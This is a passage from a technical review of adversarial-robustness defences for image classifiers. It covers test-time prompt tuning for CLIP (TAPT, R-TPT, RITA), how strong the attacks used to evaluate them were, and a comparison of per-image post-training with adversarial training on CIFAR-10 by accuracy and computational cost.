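Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with four vectors that gradient descent can adjust. In common versions of CLIP, these vectors contain about 2,000 numbers, while the whole model has about 150 million parameters. Changing the text prompt doesn't change the image vectors, so the defender computes those only once. Sheng and colleagues make a single update and report 0.58 seconds per image, compared with 7.75 seconds for the fixed variant of post-training on a much smaller network. The two teams used different hardware, so the comparison is rough.

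AutoAttack lowers the average accuracy of undefended CLIP to about 0.1%, even with a perturbation bound of 1/255, an eighth of the usual bound on CIFAR-10.

### Test-Time Adversarial Prompt Tuning

That figure comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, who are not the group behind DENT. Their defence, Test-Time Adversarial Prompt Tuning, can adjust vectors in the image encoder as well as the text encoder. It starts from prompts that they tuned on adversarial examples from ImageNet, then adapts them to each submitted image:

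1. Make 63 randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, giving 64 views with the original.
2. Keep the 10% of views with the most confident predictions, which is about six.
3. Update the prompts once to lower a combined loss.
4. Classify the image, then return to the starting prompts.

One part of the loss is the entropy of the average prediction over the selected views. Suppose five cropped views each give "cat" a probability of 80%, while the attacked original gives "dog" 99%. The average prediction is 67% "cat" and 33% "dog", so lowering its entropy adjusts the prompts to make "cat" more likely. DENT also lowers entropy, but it has no other crops of the same image whose predictions could outweigh a wrong label.

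The other part compares the views' internal activations with statistics stored from ImageNet. At each layer $l$, let $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ be the mean and variance over the selected views. The defence has one stored set of statistics from adversarially tuned prompts and another from ordinary prompts, and it measures the distance to each:

$$A_s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\|\mu_l-\mu_{s,l}\|_1 + \|\sigma_l^2-\sigma_{s,l}^2\|_1\right), \qquad s \in \{\text{adv}, \text{clean}\}.$$

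The full loss is the entropy plus $\alpha A_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)A_{\text{clean}}$, with $\alpha = 0.5$. If a stored mean is 3 in one set and 5 in the other, every value from 3 to 5 gets the same penalty, and values outside that range get a larger one. The loss therefore keeps activations between the two stored means without favouring either set.

TAPT was tested on ImageNet and ten other datasets, covering everyday objects, textures, satellite photographs, pets, aircraft, food, flowers, cars, scenes and human actions. The best version uses separate prompts in the two encoders. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, it raised average accuracy from 17.2% with the starting prompts to 53.8% on ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP that divides images into patches 16 pixels wide. On ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 49.0%. Clean accuracy on ViT-B/16 rose by an average of 10.4 points.

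In the threat model, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters but perturbs the images "prior to inference". The paper reports no attack through the prompt update. Its results also look like those of a transfer attack. With joint prompts on ViT-B/16, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered the starting model's accuracy on the pet images from 41.4% to 31.3%, while TAPT's accuracy barely changed, from 68.7% to 69.1%.

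When the developers never reset the prompts to their starting values, average accuracy on the ten datasets fell from 47.85% to 3.79%. Resetting after every 32 images slightly improved the result on ImageNet, but the developers recommend resetting after every image because an attacker could otherwise use earlier inputs to corrupt the prompts.

*TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same group's successor to TAPT, keeps a bank of prompts and mixes them differently for each image. It reached 54.1% and 49.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on the two versions of CLIP, almost the same as TAPT's best results. In its threat model, the attacker again perturbs the images before the defence adapts.

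### R-TPT and the role of averaging

Sheng and colleagues' defence, robust test-time prompt tuning (R-TPT), needs no adversarially tuned prompts. They argue that lowering the entropy of an average can backfire, and split that entropy into two terms:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H(p^b) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D(p^b \,\|\, \bar p),$$

where $p^b$ is the prediction for view $b$, $\bar p$ is the average over $B$ views, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The last term pulls every view towards the average, which is harmful if the attacked original dominates it.

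Suppose the defender selects two views, the attacked original, which the classifier gives a 99% probability of "dog", and a crop, which it gives a 70% probability of "cat". The average prediction is 64.5% "dog", so lowering the average's entropy pushes both views towards "dog", the wrong label. R-TPT drops the divergence term and lowers each view's entropy separately. The crop then pulls towards "cat" about four times as hard as the original pulls towards "dog", because entropy changes little when a prediction is already almost certain.

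After the update, R-TPT averages the predictions for all the views. It gives more weight to views whose image vectors are close to those of their nearest neighbours, so the attacked original gets a weight close to zero.

Averaging does most of the work. On eight datasets, with an older version of CLIP and a bound of 1/255, Sheng and colleagues measured these average accuracies on attacked images:

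| Components | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Prompt update only | 3.6% |
| Averaging over views only | 41.3% |
| Weighted averaging, no prompt update | 44.3% |
| Weighted averaging and prompt update | 45.8% |

Plain averaging accounts for 38.9 of the 43.4 points gained, and adding the prompt update to weighted averaging contributes only 1.5. Sheng and colleagues explain that a new prompt moves the boundary between classes only slightly, while an attack moves the image vector far across it. Cropping disrupts the perturbation because it changes the image itself.

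The aircraft dataset's column in the results looks wrong, because every method, even CLIP without a defence, has the same accuracy on attacked images as on clean ones. Leaving that dataset out would not change the overall pattern.

The number of views determines much of the computation required. Kim and Um (2026) report in *SS-TPT* that reducing R-TPT from 63 augmented views to 15 lowered its robust accuracy on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, by more than 10 points. Sheng and colleagues, however, lost only one point when classifying human actions after going from 64 views to 16. Kim and Um's method scores each view by how stable its prediction is under small changes and how close it lies to the other views. It then restores the divergence term, but pulls predictions towards the highest-scoring views.

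### RITA and optimal transport

*Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents RITA, a method that compares the whole set of views with several text prompts for each class. It uses optimal transport, which finds the way to match two sets of points with the smallest total distance. The distance between a view and a prompt is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors.

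Suppose an image has two views and the class "cat" has two prompts. The costs of matching the first view to the first and second prompts are 0.70 and 0.75, and the costs for the second view are 0.80 and 0.72. The matching with the lowest average cost, 0.71, pairs the first view with the first prompt and the second view with the second. If the best matching for "dog" had an average cost of 0.74, RITA would rank "cat" above "dog". The full method uses 64 views and four prompts per class, and it can split a view between prompts.

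RITA also stores confident views from earlier images and compares new images with them. An attacker might be able to influence later predictions through this store, although Zhu and colleagues state that every method in their comparison handles each image independently. It is unclear how much the store helps. In their ablation, adding it raises robust accuracy on ViT-B/32 from 49.4% to 55.0%, but in their main results the complete method reaches 49.7% under what appear to be the same conditions.

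On ViT-B/16, RITA's accuracy under PGD at 1/255 was 52.7%, compared with 50.5% for R-TPT and 51.6% for plain averaging. At 4/255, RITA's accuracy fell to 35.0%. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) find a similar weakness in defences that correct the image without training, and attribute it to a correction strength that suits only a narrow range of attacks.

### What the attackers knew

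Sheng and colleagues computed their attacks on the original, unadapted CLIP, as did Zhu and colleagues. Both call this realistic, because CLIP's weights are public and an attacker may not know what a particular user has added. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) and *FPT-Noise* (2025) make the same assumption for defences that add a counter-perturbation to the image. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls this the "standard white-box" setting, although it states that attackers are unaware of the defence. These are all base-only attackers, and the assumption that they don't know the defence fails once the defence is public too.

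Zhu and colleagues tried an attack that accounts for the random augmentations. They call it adaptive, but they do not describe it as attacking the prompt update, the matching or the stored views. The table shows average accuracy on eight datasets with ViT-B/16 and a bound of 1/255.

| Attack | CLIP alone | R-TPT | RITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 1.4% | 48.2% | 50.5% |
| PGD | 1.8% | 50.5% | 52.7% |
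| AutoAttack | 3.2% | 52.6% | 55.4% |
| Aware of augmentations | 6.1% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| DI | 4.9% | 44.2% | 46.2% |

The ranking of the attacks is suspicious because a single FGSM step did more damage to both defences than PGD or AutoAttack, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. The attack that should have exploited the augmentations was no stronger than PGD. DI, an existing attack that randomly resizes the image at each step so that the perturbation transfers better, was weaker than PGD against CLIP alone but lowered RITA's accuracy by another 6.5 points. Perturbations that survive resizing seem to survive some of the defence's cropping too, so a careful attack on the averaged views would probably do more damage.

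Such an attack is computationally feasible. An attacker could average gradients over random crops (EoT) and differentiate through R-TPT's single update while holding the choice of views constant. Running R-TPT five times at each of 20 attack steps would take about a minute per image at its published speed, or 16 hours for 1,000 images, plus time for the extra gradient computations.

No one appears to have published an independent test of TAPT, R-TPT or RITA with an attack through the whole defence. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) also finds that R-TPT greatly improves accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, from 1.1% to 82.1%. The 82.1% is not comparable with post-training's 64.5%, because CLIP is a larger model trained on far more data, and attacks on it usually have tighter bounds than 8/255.

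*ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that the robust accuracy of prompt-tuned image classifiers trained with existing adversarial methods fell to almost zero when the attacker included the tuned prompt in each gradient computation. This earlier result is for fixed prompts, but it gives some reason for caution.

### Agreement among views and labelled training images

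Unlike post-training, R-TPT and RITA use no labelled images of the task's classes. They rely on CLIP's existing knowledge and on agreement among altered views of the test image. TAPT uses labelled ImageNet images to prepare its starting prompts, but no labelled images while adapting.

Agreement between views shows that a prediction stays the same when the image is cropped, which is useful if cropping removes the perturbation's effect. If an attacker makes most views wrongly favour "dog", the defence returns "dog". *ATAC* similarly criticises R-TPT, arguing that confident wrong predictions from attacked views can still cause it to misclassify the image.

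### Gains over adversarially trained models

Most of the large gains are on versions of CLIP that had almost no robustness to begin with. The results below include versions whose image encoders were adversarially fine-tuned using the TeCoA, PMG or FARE method. Rows from different papers are not comparable, because the datasets and perturbation bounds differ.

| Defence | Base model | Adversarially trained? | No adaptation | Averaging only | Full defence |
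|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPT | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Starting prompts only | 17.2% | Not reported | 53.8% |
| R-TPT | CLIP ViT-B/16 | No | 3.0% | 33.7% | 41.2% |
| R-TPT | TeCoA ViT-B/32 | Yes | 13.1% | 19.8% | 21.7% |
| RITA | CLIP ViT-B/16 | No | 1.8% | 51.6% | 52.7% |
| RITA | TeCoA | Yes | 23.8% | 30.9% | 31.7% |
| RITA | PMG | Yes | 26.1% | 31.5% | 32.6% |
| RITA | FARE | Yes | 23.3% | 39.9% | 41.0% |

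On the adversarially trained models, the full defences gained between 6.5 and 17.7 points, and averaging alone gave most of that gain. These results are the closest match to post-training, which also starts from a robust model, but the attacks again did not take the adaptation into account.

Sheng and colleagues also compared R-TPT on ordinary CLIP with adversarially trained models. With ViT-B/32 and a bound of 4/255, R-TPT scored 36.6%, TeCoA 32.2% and FARE 40.3%. But the same TeCoA model, with the same clean accuracy of 33.4%, scored only 13.1% in their other test. They probably attacked TeCoA itself in that test, but reused images computed on ordinary CLIP in the comparison with R-TPT. If so, switching to FARE's fixed weights protected against those images better than adapting the prompts did.

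## Comparison with adversarial training alone

Post-training repeats its computation for every image. A defender could instead use that computation to train a better network before deployment, then classify each image in a single pass. Adversarial training has improved a great deal since the two kinds of base model appeared, and the best fixed networks now classify about 74% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

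### Why the 64.5% does not beat the published figures

Yan and Ng point out that their best post-training result is higher than the published figures for TRADES and for UAT++, a form of adversarial training that uses 80 million extra unlabelled images. The last column below adds the AutoAttack results from RobustBench's public ranking.

| Defence | Clean images | Yan and Ng's comparison | AutoAttack, RobustBench |
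|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-FGSM base model | 83.80% | 46.81% | 43.21% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 53.08% |
| UAT++ | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.03% |
| Fast-FGSM with fixed post-training | 85.56% | 64.48% | No result |

The first three rows report attacks on the network's own weights, while in the last row the weights changed after the attack. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 14.2 points higher when the attacker used a separately trained copy, although the network was no more robust. A similar gain would raise TRADES to about 71%, well above post-training. The gain varies a lot with the attack, so 71% is only an illustration, but it shows that the table's ranking depends on how each network was attacked.

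Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so the true robust accuracy of the post-trained Fast-FGSM model could be anywhere below 64.48%, including below that of TRADES. But a thoroughly tested fixed network that scores well above 64.48% is very probably more robust than the post-trained model.

An attack on the right weights can still be too weak. UAT++ lost 7.6 points under AutoAttack, far more than the 0.8 points by which post-training appears to beat it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a similar drop for a network trained on single-step attacks, from 51.31% under 50-step PGD to 42.43% under AutoAttack. The ordinary variant of post-training also fine-tunes on single-step attacks, so its 20-step PGD result could be too high for this reason as well.

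### Larger networks, synthetic images and longer training

The table shows the progress of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255. Accuracies on attacked images come from AutoAttack, or from additional attacks where those gave lower figures. The first number in the name of a WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, is its depth in layers, and the second is its width relative to the usual version.

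| Date | Architecture | Images beyond CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES) | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| March 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra real images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
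| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer, ViT-L/2 | 50 million synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, published in March 2021, nine months before Yan and Ng's paper, describes a network with higher robust accuracy than post-training achieved, under stronger attacks aimed at the network's own weights. However, the network is much larger than Yan and Ng's base model and used extra data.

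Comparing models of the same size is fairer. The Fast-FGSM base model is a PreActResNet-18, a fairly small 18-layer network. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained the same architecture on 100 million synthetic images and reached 58.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, 15.3 points above the Fast-FGSM model. This gain is almost as large as the 17.7 points that Yan and Ng report, but it was measured under direct attacks, and the extra training data does not slow down classification.

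Synthetic images come from a generative model trained to produce new pictures like those in CIFAR-10. They address the shortage of data that Schmidt and colleagues blamed for poor robustness on new images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) measured their value most clearly, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and learns how the patches relate, on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.85% with only real images to 73.77% with 90% synthetic images.

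Accuracy under AutoAttack rose with both network size and training time. The smaller transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000. The larger one reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, the published training speed implies that the last of these runs took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips.

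The 74.97% is the highest figure in the table, but it comes from the developers' own test. As of April 2026, RobustBench did not list this network, and the best entry on RobustBench was the 73.71% from 2024. The ranking may lag behind the literature. In August 2025, the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms showed that RobustBench's code had last changed in March 2025.

### How much further scaling could go

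The 73.71% network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E .$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, and the second shrinks as $D$ grows. $E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. Better synthetic images lower both $B$ and $E$.

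The fit implies that a developer should enlarge the network and the dataset at roughly the same rate. With 100 times the computation, the best choice is a network about 9 times as large, trained on about 11 times as many images. Earlier teams had used networks too large for their data. Using the same amount of training computation as the 2023 network in the table, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with less than a third of the parameters and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

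They also calculated that halving a network's size from this optimum requires only about 10% more training computation for the same expected loss, because extra training images make up for the missing parameters. This slightly increases the computation used once, in training, to reduce the computation needed for every later classification, whereas post-training does the reverse.

However, the formula predicts that accuracy on attacked images will level off near 90% as training scales up, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Approaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern data-centre graphics cards. The network that reached 73.71% took a little over $10^{21}$, about a billionth as many. Extrapolating that far is uncertain, but it suggests that computation alone will not close the gap.

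Part of the gap may be impossible to close. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the perturbation had hidden the original object or created a recognisable object of another class. Excluding those images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%. The panel was small, but if their judgements are right, no defence, adaptive or fixed, should be expected to reach 100% accuracy at this perturbation bound.

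*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the success rate of attacks by about 13 points. Those attacks used random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker who follows the network's gradients.

### What RobustBench excludes

As of May 2026, *RobustBench*, the benchmark's software documentation by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, still limits entries to defences that meet three conditions. The network's output must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image, the network must make no random choices, and it must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Post-training breaks the last two conditions, so it is still ineligible.

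Their reason is that defences outside these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees, which post-training lacks. The exclusion means that the ranking has no figure for post-training and that AutoAttack alone could not supply a reliable one, but it is not evidence that post-training fails.

AutoAttack can overstate how much a defence adds to adversarial training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) developed MeanSparse, which modifies an already trained robust network so that it ignores small variations in its internal features. Adding MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' best network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but Auto-PGD with BPDA lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. With another base network, MeanSparse scored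 72.08% under AutoAttack and 68.94% under the stronger attack, compared with 71.07% for the base network alone. AutoAttack overestimated MeanSparse even though MeanSparse is much easier to test than post-training, since it makes no random choices and doesn't adapt to the image.

### The cost of each image

Yan and Ng timed their method on one Quadro RTX 6000 graphics card:

| | Base model | Fixed variant | Ordinary variant |
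|---|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 0.00173 seconds | 7.75 seconds | 12.78 seconds |
| Relative to the base model | 1 | About 4,500 | About 7,400 |
| Time for 10,000 images | 17 seconds | 21.5 hours | 35.5 hours |

Croce and colleagues tested nine adaptive defences. The slowest took 518 times as long to run as its base model, and the researchers questioned whether defences this slow are practical.

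The timings also make it much more plausible that post-training makes 50 weight updates on batches of 256 images, as the description of the experiments implies, than 12,800 updates, as Yan and Ng's pseudocode suggests. If the fixed variant made 12,800 updates, each would take at most 0.6 milliseconds. The network needs 1.73 milliseconds just to classify one image, and an update also requires a backward pass.

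Wong and colleagues trained the Fast-FGSM model in about 12 minutes. Post-training takes that long to process 93 images with the fixed variant, or 56 with the ordinary one. The fixed variant needs 21.5 hours for the CIFAR-10 test set, enough time to train the base model more than 100 times. The table compares post-training with Fast-FGSM training and two slower ways of training a robust network.

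| Training before deployment | Time | Equivalent images, fixed variant | Equivalent images, ordinary variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-FGSM (Wong and colleagues) | 12 minutes | 93 | 56 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (Jeddi and colleagues) | 486 minutes | About 3,800 | About 2,300 |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues' code) | 83 hours | About 38,600 | About 23,400 |

These counts are approximate because the teams did not all use the same graphics card. The first row shows only how much computation post-training takes, since training the same network again in the same way would not make it more robust. But a developer could use those 12 minutes to train a replacement network with private random choices. This would be a version of transductive adversarial training that takes less computation. Transductive adversarial training kept part of its gain under the strongest attack tried.

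The best fixed networks take far more computation to train. At the speed implied by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate, $10^{21}$ operations take about 27 days on one modern data-centre card, about as long as post-training takes for 300,000 images at Yan and Ng's speed. Post-training would also run faster on such a card, so the break-even point is probably above 300,000 images. But a defender who needs a CIFAR-10 classifier can download many of the trained networks from RobustBench, so only a new task requires the full training.

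Large networks are also slower to run, but even one that took 100 times as long as the Fast-FGSM model would take 0.17 seconds per image and be about 45 times faster than the fixed variant.

Preparing the ordinary variant's 45 specialised networks in advance would cut its time per image to about a tenth of a second, but it would also remove the fresh random choices for each image, which Yan and Ng consider one of the method's strengths.

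### Fine-tuning once before deployment

In 2020, Jeddi and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned it only once, on PGD examples for 10 epochs. The resulting network correctly classified 88.15% of clean images and 51.7% of images attacked with 20-step PGD. They list 45.84% for Mądry and colleagues' network. By their count, that network took 5,418 minutes to train, compared with 486 minutes for the fine-tuning. The 486 minutes seem to exclude the initial training on clean images, and the two networks differ slightly in architecture.

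Adding 500,000 extra images to the initial training, but not to the fine-tuning, raised robust accuracy slightly, to 52.8%. On ImageNet, at a bound of 2/255, one-off fine-tuning reached 43.0%, slightly below the 45.0% for full PGD training, but took 32 hours instead of about 280. Fine-tuning a network pre-trained on about a billion images reached 50.5%.

These results show that brief adversarial fine-tuning can produce lasting robustness. They are not an exact control for post-training, because Jeddi and colleagues started from networks with no robustness, whereas Yan and Ng started from one that had already been adversarially trained. Jeddi and colleagues also do not report AutoAttack results.

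Yan and Ng already ran part of a closer control when they fine-tuned the Fast-FGSM model on random training images, which raised its accuracy on images attacked beforehand to 57.90%. Because that fine-tuning doesn't use the submitted image, a defender could do it once, in about 13 seconds, before deploying the model.

The comparison is incomplete without a direct attack on that fine-tuned network. If the network still scored close to 57.90%, the defender would have most of post-training's gain with no extra computation per image. If it fell back to about 46.8%, the 11-point gain would have come from attacking outdated weights. Either result would weaken the case for fine-tuning on every image, and the experiment would take only minutes.

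### Rare, high-stakes queries

Yan and Ng accept that post-training is too slow for many uses and propose it for systems that need robustness more than speed. Their example is a government website that asks people to upload a photograph of an identity document. A fraudster might print false details on a blank sheet and add a perturbation so that the system accepts the sheet as a driving licence. They argue that few people use such a system at once and that a ten-second delay is tolerable.

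At 100 uploads a day, the fixed variant would be affordable to run because it would occupy one graphics card for about 13 minutes a day. But a card can handle only about 11,000 images a day, so anyone who submitted an image every eight seconds could keep it busy and delay everyone else.

The security argument is weaker. People who forge identity documents have a strong reason to study the defence, and they can simulate it on their own computers before uploading anything. Yan and Ng's figures are for an attacker who doesn't do this, so they are least informative about the setting where the stakes are highest.

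The perturbation bound also makes little sense for a forged document, because a fraudster can print any pattern on the sheet and doesn't have to stay within 8/255 of an original photograph. The argument for the neighbour class relies on that bound. Yan and Ng tested only CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, so the effects of printing, lighting and camera angle are unknown.

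Post-training would also require the system to keep labelled training images available while it runs. For identity documents, those could be photographs of real people's licences and passports, which an agency may not want to store on a server that accepts public uploads.

If a ten-second delay is acceptable, the agency could instead run a much larger adversarially trained network, or several, and still answer in less time than that. With only 100 uploads a day, it could also have a person check every document that the classifier is about to accept.

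Yan and Ng also argue that post-training is practical because it works with an existing robust model and avoids training it again. This matters most when training takes days and queries are few. But each round of post-training would be slower on a larger model, and the gain may be smaller on a better base model. No one appears to have tried post-training on a network with 70% robust accuracy, which is where a defender would now start.
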